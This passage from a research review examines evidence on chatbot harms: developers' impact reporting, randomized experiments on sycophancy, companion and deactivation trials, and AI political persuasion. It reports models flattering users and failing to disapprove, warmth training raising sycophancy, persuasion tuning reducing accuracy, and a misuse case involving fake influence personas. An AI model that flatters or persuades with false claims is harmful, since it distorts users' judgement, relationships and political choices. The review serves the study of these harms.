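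Developers averaged 0.77 points and third parties 2.64. Part of this difference comes from how Reuel and colleagues collected their sources. They included developers' release reports whether or not these discussed social impact, but found third-party papers by searching for evaluations of the seven subjects. A developer that reported nothing could therefore score 0, while a third party that reported nothing would not normally enter the sample. The points also measure how fully someone reported a test, which may have little to do with how good the test was.

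Changes within companies are stronger evidence because they compare each company with its own earlier reporting. Meta reported its bias tests in detail for its early language models but mentioned them only vaguely for its most recent one. Reporting on environmental costs fell sharply across the sample after the third quarter of 2023. Developers had already measured and published this information, so difficulty alone does not explain the decline.

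Reuel and colleagues also interviewed ten people at commercial and non-profit developers in September 2025. One said that evaluations often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". Others said they lacked staff and accepted methods. Ten people are too few to represent the industry, and most came from Europe and North America, but their accounts fit the pattern in the reports.

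Outsiders could supply only some of the information that developers did not publish. They published thorough tests of bias and sensitive content, which required only access to the model, but almost nothing on the working conditions of data labellers, because the developer holds that information. Research on harms after release is divided in a similar way, because anyone can test a model for flattery but only the provider knows how many people use it every day.

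The study provides little direct evidence about those harms. Reuel and colleagues deliberately excluded effects on people and society, such as changes in trust or inequality, because these depend on how people use a model. A developer could score 3 on all seven subjects without studying any users. In this study, "after release" refers to when someone published a test. Most of the later sources report the kind of evaluation that the developer could have run before releasing the model.

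### Whether testing before release should come first

These counts describe where research effort went, but they don't settle the dispute over whether it went to the wrong place. There is a serious case for giving priority to tests before release.

The case for testing before release begins with harms that nobody can undo. If a model helps someone build a biological weapon, monitoring will reveal this too late. A developer that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, cannot recall every copy. For such risks, prevention is the only adequate response, and testing before release gives the developer a chance to withhold the model. A flattering chatbot seems less dangerous because its developer can restore an earlier version, as OpenAI did within days, and most users will come to no lasting harm.

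Some people take the argument much further. Silva quotes Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extreme risks, as saying that after extinction "all these other issues cease to even matter". Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, also called the prospect of machines displacing humans a more serious threat than bias and discrimination.

Tegmark's point supports a ranking of risks, but a ranking does not determine how many researchers should work on each. If extinction is the worst outcome, preventing it deserves a great deal of effort, but beyond some point another researcher may achieve more by working on a different risk. Researchers also have different skills, so a clinical psychologist who stops studying dependence on chatbots will probably not start designing tests for biological weapons.

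Silva's deeper objection is that the people who set priorities also decide what counts as a catastrophe. In Silva's view, they call even severe harm to one group "bias" and reserve "catastrophe" for hypothetical harm to everyone. Someone who accepts that human extinction would be worse than any existing harm can still agree with part of this. Companies' safety frameworks, which specify the test results that should trigger new precautions, mostly cover weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. According to Silva, Nvidia's and Cohere's frameworks include a trigger for discriminatory harm, but most others don't.

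A test can block a launch only if somebody has chosen to run it, has decided what result is unacceptable, and is willing to act on it. OpenAI's August 2026 release, for example, went ahead despite a significantly worse result on self-harm.

Harms that appear after release are also not always easy to reverse. If OpenAI withdraws a model that encourages a user's delusions, that does not undo a suicide or restore a marriage. If a model slowly made people more dependent, its developer might not notice and withdraw it for months, and restoring the old version would not necessarily restore users' old habits.

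Testing before release and research on harms after it depend on each other. Developers need evidence from users to learn which behaviours are worth testing for and whether their tests measure anything that matters to them. OpenAI's method of replaying past conversations through a new model, for instance, requires records of real use. Good tests in turn help developers avoid repeating failures, which leaves less to monitor for after release.

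On balance, the argument from irreversible harm justifies putting tests first when a developer decides whether to release a model with dangerous capabilities. It does not justify doing almost no research on users, or pre-deployment research as a whole, much of which serves other purposes. For example, Delaney and colleagues point out that training on human feedback began as a safety technique and also made chatbots more useful to customers.

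### Why paper counts cannot set the right share

Even someone with a firm view on this dispute could not determine the correct share of papers from any of these counts, partly because papers differ enormously in size. Phang and colleagues' study of millions of ChatGPT conversations counts as one paper, and so does a small test that a student runs on a single model in a weekend.

Much relevant work also never becomes a paper. Delaney and colleagues explain that companies may keep safety research private because it would help competitors or attackers, or because writing a paper takes time. Staff who monitor ChatGPT's telemetry do post-deployment work every day without publishing it. Google DeepMind published far fewer papers in 2024 than in 2023, and Strauss and colleagues mention competition as a possible reason. A falling count could therefore mean less research, more secrecy, or a counting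 error. Delaney and colleagues had to correct their own survey after finding that faulty code had excluded some relevant papers.

The larger problem is that a share of papers doesn't measure the value of the next study. Suppose, for illustration, that the benefit of research on a problem grows as w log n, where n is the number of papers and w is a weight for how much is at stake. One more paper then adds roughly w/n, so each adds less than the one before. If papers on both problems cost the same, a funder does best by dividing them in proportion to the weights, because w/n is then equal for both and moving money between them would bring no gain.

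Someone who thinks catastrophic risks matter nine times as much as harms to users' judgement and relationships would then want 10% of papers to address those harms. Someone who thinks catastrophic risks matter a thousand times as much would want about 0.1%. A share of 0.4% is far too small for the first person and more than enough for the second. They could accept every number that Strauss and colleagues report and still disagree about whether the share is too small, because they weigh the risks differently.

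Delaney and colleagues say funders should consider more than weights, including how promising an approach is, whether it brings side benefits or risks, and whether a particular institution is well placed to pursue it. They also recommend looking at what companies are likely to do without outside money. By that standard, long studies of users are a reasonable choice for public funders, because developers have weak commercial reasons to publish them and universities have experience with human participants that most AI laboratories lack. Interpretability and attacks on safeguards, by contrast, already attract hundreds of papers.

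A funder would learn more by asking which decisions lack evidence. For example, OpenAI's scores show that GPT-5 flatters less than GPT-4o did, but however many more papers measured only such scores, the company still would not know whether the reduction is enough.

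## Experiments on sycophancy and prolonged chatbot use

To judge how much flattery is too much, researchers have to measure its effects on people, most reliably through randomised experiments. Most experiments on sycophancy cover a single conversation, though a few follow people for two to four weeks.

### How often models side with the user

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Science, 2026), Cheng, Lee and colleagues first measured how often eleven models endorse what a user has done or plans to do. They used the 3,027 requests for advice from the earlier test of social sycophancy, 2,000 Reddit posts whose writers the forum had judged to be in the wrong, and 6,560 statements describing potentially harmful acts, such as lying about sent documents or faking a signature.

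The researchers' headline result is that models affirmed users' actions "49% more often" than humans did, meaning 49 percentage points. On the requests for advice, humans endorsed the action in 39% of the answers that took a clear side, and the models did so in 77% to 94%, or 87% on average. The models' average is 48 points above the human rate and more than double it. A rate 49% higher would have been only 58%. The Decoder also reads the paper's chart in percentage points. The 49 is probably the average of the results on the three sets of text, which were 48, 51 and 47. Only the first compares models with a human rate that could have varied. The 51 comes from Reddit posts, where the human rate is zero because the researchers selected posts that the forum had condemned, and the 47 is the models' own rate of endorsing harmful acts.

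These rates leave out most of the answers. A language model labelled each answer as open endorsement, open disapproval, implicit endorsement or neutral. Two people who checked a sample agreed on only 49% of it when they used all four labels, but on 84% when they only had to tell open endorsement from open disapproval. Cheng and colleagues therefore counted only those two kinds. The preprint of the same title (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) gives enough detail to calculate shares of all the answers to the requests for advice.

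| Share of all answers | Humans | Average of 11 models |
|---|---|---|
| Openly endorsed the action | 12% | 25% |
| Openly disapproved of it | 19% | 3% |
| Implicit endorsement or neutral | 69% | 72% |

On this count, the models openly endorsed the user's action about twice as often as humans did, and the gap was 13 percentage points rather than 48. Mistral-7B and a Qwen model were at about the human level. Humans expressed disapproval six times as often as the models, which is a bigger difference than the one in endorsement. Much of the models' social sycophancy therefore consists of failing to tell people they are wrong.

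The same data show a less consistent improvement from GPT-4o to GPT-5 than OpenAI's own sycophancy test, on which GPT-5 scored far better. When the models took a clear side in response to the requests for advice, both endorsed the user's action 91% of the time. GPT-5 openly took the user's side in 39% of all its answers, compared with 19% for GPT-4o. It endorsed the harmful acts somewhat less often, at 57% compared with 67%. A developer can evidently reduce one kind of sycophancy while leaving another largely unchanged.

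### One conversation about a quarrel

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 participants in the United States. In the first two, participants imagined that they had written one of four Reddit posts. The forum's users had found the author at fault in each case, but GPT-4o had not. One author had shared the news of his wife's pregnancy at a family Christmas three weeks after his sister-in-law's miscarriage. Participants read either GPT-4o's defence of the author or a reply in the same style that agreed with the forum's users. In the third experiment, they discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a modified GPT-4o for eight rounds.

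Participants then rated, on seven-point scales, how much they had been in the right and how willing they were to repair the relationship, for instance by apologising. The table shows the difference in points between the sycophantic group and the other group.

| Experiment | Participants | Feeling in the right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, with a warm or machine-like reply | 804 | +2.07 | −1.34 |
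| Imagined conflict, with a reply said to come from a person or an AI | 801 | +1.55 | −1.04 |
| Own conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.03 | −0.49 |

All six differences are statistically significant, meaning that chance alone would rarely produce differences so large. Expressing them in standard deviations, a measure of how much people's answers vary, allows comparison with other trials. By convention, 0.2 standard deviations is a small effect and 0.5 is a medium one. Judging from the paper's margins of error, the live chat changed people's sense of being right by about 0.6 standard deviations and their willingness to repair by about 0.25.

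A warm, chatty tone made no significant difference to either rating, and neither did whether the reply was labeled as written by a person or an AI. Participants trusted a reply more when they believed a person had written it, but flattery influenced them about equally either way. A colder tone or a notice that the adviser is an AI is therefore unlikely to protect people from flattery. Participants in the live chat also rated the flattering chatbot's answers 9% higher for quality and rated their likelihood of returning to it 13% higher.

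Participants wrote a message to the other person in the conflict, which was the closest thing to a measure of behaviour. Of those who had read a critical reply, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read a flattering one.

The main weakness of these experiments is the comparison group. The researchers instructed the non-sycophantic chatbot in the live chat to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". The 1.03-point difference could have arisen because flattery made people surer of themselves, because criticism made them less sure, or both. Without a neutral chatbot, nobody can tell how much each contributed. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge this and explain that people often read "neutral" replies as agreement.

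Ibrahim and colleagues later ran an experiment on conflicts with 1,099 people that did include a neutral chatbot. After one conversation, users of the sycophantic version were no more inclined to blame the other person than users of the neutral one, and no worse at taking that person's perspective. This suggests that part of the difference Cheng and colleagues found came from their critical chatbot, although the two studies measured slightly different outcomes.

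It is also unclear who was in the wrong in the conflicts discussed in the live chat. To limit distress, the researchers asked for everyday conflicts in which either side might have a point, such as not inviting a sibling to a party. A participant who becomes less willing to apologise may be making a mistake, or may owe no apology. The imagined conflicts avoid this problem because the forum had reached a verdict on them, but participants in that experiment were judging someone else's quarrel.

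The "dependence" in the paper's title refers to participants' trust in the chatbot and their stated willingness to use it again. An experiment with one conversation cannot show emotional dependence, which is a much stronger condition.

### Training a model to sound warm

Cheng and colleagues varied a reply's tone while keeping its content the same, but training a model to sound warmer may change both. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) tested this in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*. They trained models on replies rewritten under instructions to show empathy, offer reassurance and sound like a trusted friend while preserving all factual details. The models became less accurate and more sycophantic. Nature published the study in 2026 with the title softened to state only that such training "can" have these effects.

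Because the instructions were to preserve the facts, false statements in the training examples should not have caused the loss of accuracy. A model that learns to comfort people may also learn to avoid contradicting them. The finding is about models, not their users, but it shows how a developer could make a chatbot sycophantic while aiming only for a friendlier tone.

### Three weeks of personal advice

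Ibrahim and colleagues conducted five studies with 3,075 people in total, including the three-week experiment that found slightly lower satisfaction with social contact. They used a neutral chatbot for comparison throughout. GPT-4o tends to validate users even without being told to, so they had it write an ordinary reply and then removed any validating language in a second step.

The first three studies examined what people get from flattery in the short term. In the first, 228 people rated the support they wanted, and looked for understanding and validation much more from friends and family than from AI. In the second, 391 people discussed a personal problem with one of the chatbots. Those who used the sycophantic one rated it higher for understanding (by 0.54 standard deviations) and validation (0.73). In the third, 592 people had a similar conversation and then imagined raising the same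 problem with someone close to them. Those who had used the sycophantic chatbot expected to need more effort to be understood (0.18 standard deviations) and felt more strongly that they had already talked about the problem enough (0.26).

The three-week study tested whether such effects last. It had 1,364 participants in four groups. Three groups used a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, and the fourth used none. Each chatbot user had twelve conversations of at least seven turns. The researchers supplied topics in which the user was considering or had done something unwise, such as neglecting sleep or ending a friendship, so that uncritical support could do some harm. The table compares the sycophantic group with the neutral one.

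| Outcome after three weeks | Difference in standard deviations | Statistically significant |
|---|---|---|
| Preference for advice from the chatbot over close friends and family | +0.19 | Yes |
| Feeling understood by other people | −0.08 | No |
| Intellectual humility | +0.01 | No |
| Rating oneself above the average person | +0.06 | No |
| Satisfaction with social contact | −0.20 | Yes |
| Time spent with other people | −0.03 | No |

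The first four rows are the study's primary outcomes, the main tests the researchers named in advance, and only one of the four showed an effect. The researchers also registered the satisfaction question in advance, but as an exploratory measure, so that result needs repeating before anyone relies on it. The difference would move a person from the 50th percentile of satisfaction to about the 42nd.

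The drop in satisfaction is also hard to explain by a loss of human support. Participants did not feel significantly less understood by other people or spend less time with them. But they felt almost as well understood by the sycophantic chatbot as by other people, with a gap of only 0.13 points, compared with 0.56 for the neutral chatbot. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that people began to judge their friends by a higher standard. Their statistical analysis is consistent with this, but they could not randomly assign how understood someone felt, so the evidence for this explanation is weaker than the evidence for the drop in satisfaction.

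In the fifth study, 500 people tried all three chatbots for three turns each, without knowing which was which, and chose one to continue with. Of these, 54.6% chose the sycophantic chatbot, compared with the third expected by chance. They mostly said it understood them best or was easiest to talk to, and were no more likely than others to say it gave the most useful advice. This supports Cheng and colleagues' concern that users reward flattery, although almost half the participants preferred a chatbot that didn't flatter them.

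### Companion chatbots

People also use chatbots made for friendship or romance. Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, randomly assigned 183 people to spend at least ten minutes a day for 21 days either chatting with Replika, a popular companion chatbot, or playing word games such as Wordle. Participants uploaded screenshots to prove they had done their task, which they did on average 6.6 days a week.

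Among the 155 people who finished, the groups did not differ significantly in loneliness, in social health (measured by a questionnaire on belonging and relationships), or in how they thought the task had affected their social lives. Replika users reported a stronger wish for company and support on day 7 (1.95 against 1.46 on a five-point scale) and day 14, but the difference had disappeared by day 21.

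These null results are limited evidence of safety. With about 78 people in each group, the trial had only about a one in four chance of detecting an effect of 0.2 standard deviations, the size that Ibrahim and colleagues found for satisfaction. It would probably have detected an effect of 0.5 standard deviations, so it is evidence against large changes in the average user over three weeks.

Guingrich and Graziano also found that people who saw Replika as more humanlike reported larger, mostly positive effects on their relationships. But participants were not randomly assigned to see the chatbot as humanlike, so a third factor could explain both the perception and the reported effects. The same pattern appeared more weakly among the people who played word games, which suggests that some participants give higher ratings to everything.

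In 2025, Fang led researchers at MIT and OpenAI in a four-week trial of chatbot use. Several of them also worked on Phang and colleagues' analysis of ChatGPT conversations. Guingrich and Graziano cite the trial as evidence that people can become unusually attached to chatbots, but they also cite studies that found no such attachment. They note that the trial had no control group. Without one, researchers cannot separate the effect of using a chatbot from changes that would have happened anyway.

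### Two weeks without AI

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, instead paid people to stop using AI. Their 625 participants had used ChatGPT for at least a month and spent at least 15 minutes a day on it. One group gave up AI assistants for fourteen days. The control group gave them up for one day, which made the two groups' expectations more alike. A browser extension blocked 36 AI websites and checked each person's ChatGPT account for messages sent from other devices.

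Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group than in the control group, which would move an average person from the 50th percentile of loneliness to about the 46th. The margin of error runs from nearly zero to about twice that effect. The two-week group also reported more social support (0.10) and more frequent contact in person (0.18). The groups did not differ significantly in emotional state, general psychological well-being, working time or average time spent socialising, although the gap in time spent socialising widened over the two weeks.

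Two weeks after the experiment ended, 442 participants answered another survey. Those who had given up AI for longer were still less lonely, by 0.16 standard deviations.

Flattery is unlikely to be the main explanation, because participants mostly used ChatGPT for practical purposes. Relationships and personal reflection made up only 3.2% of conversation topics. Zhao and colleagues suggest instead that an AI assistant removes occasions for small exchanges, such as asking a relative for a recipe or discussing an idea with a colleague. Some participants described this, but only 7.7% of written responses mentioned turning to people for help that AI would otherwise have given, and 42.3% reported little or no change in social life. If the explanation is correct, a chatbot could make people slightly lonelier even if its answers were faultless, so testing the answers would not reveal the problem.

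The two groups differed in payment as well as access to AI. Participants could earn an $80 bonus for two weeks of abstinence but only $5.71 for one day, which may be why 85.9% of the two-week group completed the final survey and only 74.3% of the control group did. If the control group lost more of its contented members, for example, it would look lonelier than it was. Zhao and colleagues found similar results when they adjusted for this kind of loss, but they could adjust only for characteristics they had measured. About a fifth of those who finished in the two-week group also broke the rules at some point, which probably made the measured effect smaller.

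### Adding a chatbot and taking one away

These trials each estimate a different effect, so the findings of Zhao and colleagues do not contradict the null result for Replika.

| Trial | What the groups' difference measures | Whom it concerns |
|---|---|---|
| Guingrich and Graziano | Ten minutes of Replika a day instead of word games | People willing to try a companion chatbot |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | Flattering advice instead of neutral advice | American adults discussing set topics |
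| Zhao and colleagues | Two weeks without AI instead of ordinary use | Established ChatGPT users willing to stop |

A trial that assigns a chatbot adds a fixed activity to someone's life. Ten minutes with Replika may replace ten minutes with a game, while the person's usual contact with others continues. In a deactivation study, which takes AI away, people find their own replacements, and the result depends on what those are. Someone with helpful colleagues nearby may talk to them more, while someone who works alone may use a search engine.

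Removing AI also doesn't necessarily undo the effects of adopting it. A person who has relied on ChatGPT for two years may have lost the habit of asking others, and two weeks without it may not be enough to recover that habit. Zhao and colleagues found that giving up AI reduced loneliness more among people with older accounts, while daily minutes of use made no difference. That would fit a gradual change of habits, but account age wasn't randomly assigned, so early adopters may differ from later ones in other ways.

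Deactivation studies are better for measuring a product's overall effect on its existing users. They cannot identify what caused the effect, because participants lose everything at once, including the flattery, the useful answers and the screen time. Assigning people different versions of a chatbot can isolate the effect of one feature, as Ibrahim and colleagues did with sycophancy, but it does not show whether people would be better off with no chatbot.

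Zhao and colleagues argue that experiments which introduce people to AI can study only new users, and will become harder to run as more people try it. This is somewhat too strong, because researchers can also assign a chatbot to people who already use one. Those experiments would answer the narrower question of how adding conversations to existing use affects people.

A more informative trial would randomly move some of a chatbot's existing users to a less sycophantic version for several months. Outsiders can run a similar trial with their own chatbot, but only the provider can change the product people already use. OpenAI had the means to run such a trial in April 2025, when it A/B tested the sycophantic update and measured whether users liked it.

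### How far the results apply to ordinary use

None of these trials exposed people to a chatbot, or kept them away from one, for longer than four weeks. The Replika users' greater wish for company faded within three weeks. In the study by Ibrahim and colleagues, the shift towards seeking advice from AI appeared early and persisted, while participants' feeling that the chatbot understood them kept growing. Zhao and colleagues found that the two-week group felt more competent and independent than the control group only at the follow-up survey, after two weeks of being free to use AI again. Because these effects changed in different ways over time, multiplying a three-week effect to estimate the effect of a year would be guesswork.

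The weeks-long trials recruited Americans through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Participants in the advice study talked to a chatbot four times a week because the study required it, whereas a lonely person may open one late at night and talk for hours. Zhao and colleagues accepted only people willing to stop using AI for $40 a week. Anyone who found ChatGPT very hard to give up would probably have refused, so the trial likely missed the people most relevant to research on dependence.

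An average can also hide severe harm to a few people. Each group in the three-week study had about 340 members, so if a sycophantic chatbot seriously harmed one user in a thousand, there would be only about a 29% chance of seeing at least one case in its group. Ibrahim and colleagues found no sign that the effects were stronger among people with weaker social ties or more agreeable personalities, but a check for modest differences between groups cannot rule out rare crises.

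Almost every outcome is self-reported, and self-reports can be inaccurate. In Zhao and colleagues' follow-up, the two-week group reported spending much less time on AI than the control group, a difference of 0.43 standard deviations. But among the 326 people who shared their ChatGPT records, the groups did not differ significantly in messages, sessions or time. Some people may have misremembered, or those who shared their records may not have been typical. Participants in a deactivation study also know what they have given up, and may report the benefits they expect. This is less of a problem in the advice study, where participants did not know which kind of chatbot they had.

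For their live conversations, Cheng and colleagues and Ibrahim and colleagues used versions of GPT-4o with special instructions, not products as people use them. To test how realistic their flattering version was, Cheng and colleagues gave the same conversations to ordinary GPT-4o and GPT-5. Both endorsed users' actions at rates much closer to the flattering version's than to the critical version's. The neutral chatbot in the advice study was less typical, because it needed a second step to remove validation that the model would normally have included. The flattering and neutral chatbots may therefore differ more than a commercial model and its successor do.

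The measured effects could also be underestimates, because the chatbots in the advice study lacked the memory of earlier sessions that commercial chatbots increasingly have. OpenAI has withdrawn GPT-4o from ChatGPT, and newer models may be more or less sycophantic than the versions in these trials. Outside researchers can test a new model's sycophancy at little cost by running recorded conversations through it, as Cheng and colleagues did with GPT-5, but they would need new participants to learn how its answers affect people.

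## Persuasion in experiments and in ordinary use

Experiments on persuasion are much larger than those on sycophancy or companion chatbots, partly because researchers can measure a change of opinion by asking the same question before and after a single conversation. These experiments show fairly clearly that a chatbot instructed to change people's minds about politics can often do so. Researchers know much less about who has such conversations in everyday life and what those people do afterwards.

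### Chatbots against human persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with several groups of people. Participants recruited online rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with a person or an AI that argued for it, and rated it again. Nobody told them which they were talking to. The typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted with ChatGPT about a neutral topic.

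| Human persuaders | Shift compared with control (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Online workers who did best in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI models shifted opinion by about 13 points. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. They chose the topics and were paid for about eight hours of preparation. As coaching, 43 of them practised against the AI and saw what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. They then made 54% more factual claims, but their gain in persuasiveness was small enough to be due to chance.

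The AI lost its lead only when the researchers held it to roughly the debaters' message length and speed, and it then did no better than the coached debaters. It normally wrote 294 words per message and replied almost at once, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about 95 seconds. The restriction also cut its factual claims from about 37 per conversation to 12. Across all the groups, the average number of claims closely tracked the size of the shift, so the volume of information is a plausible cause. But the restriction changed length, speed and number of claims together, so the experiment cannot isolate the effect of the claims.

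The setting favoured the AI in some ways. The human persuaders could not paste in prepared text or type while waiting for a reply, and they were strangers to the participants. A friend or a door-to-door canvasser might be more persuasive.

A further experiment measured behaviour by giving participants a £1 bonus, any part of which they could donate to Save the Children. Those who had talked to canvassers gave an average of 6.6 pence more than the control group, and those who had talked to the AI gave 21.3 pence more. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised money for the same charity for seven years. Giving away part of an unexpected pound is a small decision, and Hackenburg and colleagues caution that the effects may differ for larger donations or votes.

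### What makes a model persuasive, and at what cost in accuracy

An earlier study in *Science*, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), tested what makes models more persuasive in three experiments with 76,977 participants, 19 models and 707 political issues. Post-training aimed at persuasion, such as fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, increased persuasiveness by up to 51%, and instructions on how to persuade increased it by up to 27%. These are relative increases, not percentage points. Personalising the arguments and using larger models had smaller effects.

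The same methods made the models less accurate. The researchers checked 466,769 claims and found that accuracy fell where persuasiveness rose. David Rand, a co-author, told Science News (*Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*) that lies are not more compelling than truth. A model pushed to produce many facts may run out of accurate ones. Participants in the 2026 study could barely detect the errors, and the share of false claims in a conversation had almost no correlation (0.05) with their sense that the other side had lied or made things up. Some models were more accurate than the human persuaders and others were far less accurate, so the accuracy of a campaign's claims depends heavily on which model it chooses.

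In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, published in *Nature*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned people to chatbots that argued for one of the two leading candidates in the 2024 American presidential election or the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. The American experiment had over 2,000 participants. Bailey and Torres (2025) report in *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* that about six minutes with a pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris. Across the elections, Lin and colleagues found larger effects than researchers usually find for video advertisements.

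The Spokesman-Review reported that chatbots arguing for right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims. They did so even when instructed to stay truthful, according to a commentary quoted by Nature Asia. An AI tool checked the claims, so part of the difference could come from the tool's own errors.

### Null results and a possible explanation

Other experiments have found less persuasion. Argyle and colleagues (2025) found that personalised messages and interactive chats changed attitudes no more than a single generic message did, according to PsyPost's *Artificial intelligence reveals flaws in major theories of political persuasion* (2026). *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* tested whether GPT-4 could make 1,968 participants more or less certain of the views they already held, and found that it could only make them less certain. Cheng and colleagues' experiments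 on personal quarrels suggest that AI can strengthen people's views, but agreement may affect a political opinion differently from a judgement of one's own behaviour.

In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) compared chatbots with videos that argued for the same policies. The first experiment, with 5,198 people, used a three-minute video of a teacher. The second, with 5,267, used campaign advertisements of 30 to 60 seconds. The chatbot did not do better than the video in either experiment.

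These chatbots typically wrote 258 to 281 words in a whole conversation, fewer than the models in the 2026 study wrote in an average message. If writing more makes chatbots more persuasive, it is unsurprising that these only matched a good advertisement. The models were also older. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) tested newer ones on two of the same issues, beginning in August 2025, and found that chatbots now beat standard campaign advertisements.

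Knowing that they are talking to an AI seems to do little to protect people from persuasion. Chen and colleagues had half of their first chatbots present themselves as human and half as AI, and found no difference in effect. The participants in the *Nature* study knew that the AI would try to persuade them, and many changed their views anyway.

### How long the change lasts

Five weeks after the first experiment by Chen and colleagues, the chatbot's effect on a three-question index on immigration had fallen to 57% of its original size. On the single question of whether illegal immigrants should qualify for cheaper college tuition, support had initially risen by about 13 percentage points and was still up by about 5 at five weeks. According to published notes on *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, roughly a third of the effect lasted more than a month.

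In the longest follow-up, in September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues resurveyed 2,782 of the people who had discussed policies, in most cases ten months after the conversation. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, with a margin of error from 0.4 to 3.3, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. When participants in the charity experiment received another pound about four and a half months after their conversation, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much they gave.

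Whether the effect lasts ten months may not matter much in an election, because a campaign can reach voters in the final week. The follow-up is better evidence against the idea that single conversations change society in a lasting way. Daily use of a chatbot could renew the effect before it fades, but none of these experiments tested that.

### From a changed opinion to a changed vote

For a persuasive chatbot to affect an election, voters have to come across it, stay in the conversation, change their minds, keep their new opinion and act on it. Participants in an experiment complete the first two steps because researchers pay them to. The table shows what happens at each step when a campaign sends a million text messages.

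| Step (illustrative) | Assumed rate | People |
|---|---|---|
| Receive a text | | 1,000,000 |
| Reply | 5% | 50,000 |
| Stay for a real conversation | 20% | 10,000 |
| Come to support the campaign's position | 13% | 1,300 |
| Still support it a month later | 5 in 13 | 500 |
| Vote differently as a result | 20% | 100 |

The first two rates are within the ranges given by an executive at Vector Political, which sells AI texting, in *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI* (Javaid, 2026). The next two come from the first experiment by Chen and colleagues, and the last is invented. If all million people had talked to the chatbot, the same rates would have produced 10,000 votes, so people's reluctance to talk to a campaign's chatbot reduces the total a hundredfold.

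Chen and colleagues found similar reluctance when they ran an advertisement on Meta's platforms that offered people a dollar to talk to a chatbot. Of the 8,253 users who saw it, 73 (0.9%) wrote at least two messages. People who do take part may also differ from paid participants. Based on the transcripts, the researchers judged that people recruited through Prolific were more persuadable, or more willing to engage, than those recruited through Meta.

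Because the steps multiply, doubling either the model's persuasiveness or the reply rate would yield 200 votes in the example. But reply rates can change far more than persuasiveness can. Tappin, a co-author of both studies led by Hackenburg, argues this more generally in *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness*. Popular content often reaches tens or hundreds of times as many people as typical content, while the most persuasive messages are rarely tens of times as persuasive as average ones.

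The last step, from changed attitudes to changed behaviour, is also uncertain. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) studied petitions and donations and found that AI's effects on attitudes and on behaviour could be uncorrelated, and that conversations packed with information did less to move people to political action. A model that is good at changing people's opinions may therefore not be good at winning votes.

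Chen and colleagues also estimated that a chatbot costs $48 to $74 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for video advertising. They assumed that a chatbot keeps its full experimental effect in real life but a video keeps only 1%, the lowest figure that any of their 12 experts gave. With the experts' median estimate of 14% for video, advertising would cost about $7 per persuaded voter. They acknowledge that these assumptions are uneven, and they also count a change of opinion about a policy as a vote. The comparison is therefore weak evidence that campaigns would save money by switching to chatbots.

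### Campaigns and covert operations

Campaigns have begun using such chatbots anyway. A person usually writes the first text, and the AI takes over when the voter replies. Convos, one of the companies selling this service, worked with ten campaigns in 2025 and told Javaid that it aimed for more than a hundred in 2026. Vector Political reported 2.5 million texts and 20,000 to 30,000 conversations that year, or about one conversation for every 100 texts, though it said some people talk to its chatbot for hours.

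In a 2026 race for the Wisconsin Supreme Court, the group Defend Our Courts sent texts supporting Chris Taylor to over 1.1 million people it had identified as undecided. More than 10,000 responded, according to Wisconsin Public Radio. At that response rate, the example above would produce about 18 votes instead of 100.

These figures come from organisations that sell or use the technology, and they count messages and replies. They don't compare voters who received a text with similar voters who didn't, so we can't tell from them whether the texts changed anyone's vote. *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (2025) examined another real product and found no improvement in results. But it concerns petitions, so it provides little evidence about chatbots that argue back.

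Covert operations are harder to measure. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers activity that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including influence operations, and lists state propaganda institutions among the users involved. According to Software Plaza's *Claude AI exploited in global influence campaign using 100+ fake political personas*, an earlier Anthropic report described a campaign that used over 100 fake political personas to build relationships slowly instead of trying to spread one message widely.

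Such reports are good evidence that people attempt this. They can't establish how common it is, because a developer sees only its own service and Anthropic selected its most notable cases. A count of personas also doesn't show whether readers believed them. Some operators may avoid the large developers too. LSE's *Chatbots can influence political views* reports a warning from the *Science* study's researchers that even groups with limited computing power could train their own persuasive models and so bypass developers' safeguards.

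### Influence that nobody intended

A campaign has to attract voters to its chatbot, but people who ask ChatGPT about a tax proposal start the conversation themselves. The operator may not be trying to persuade them, but any answer will include some facts and leave out others.

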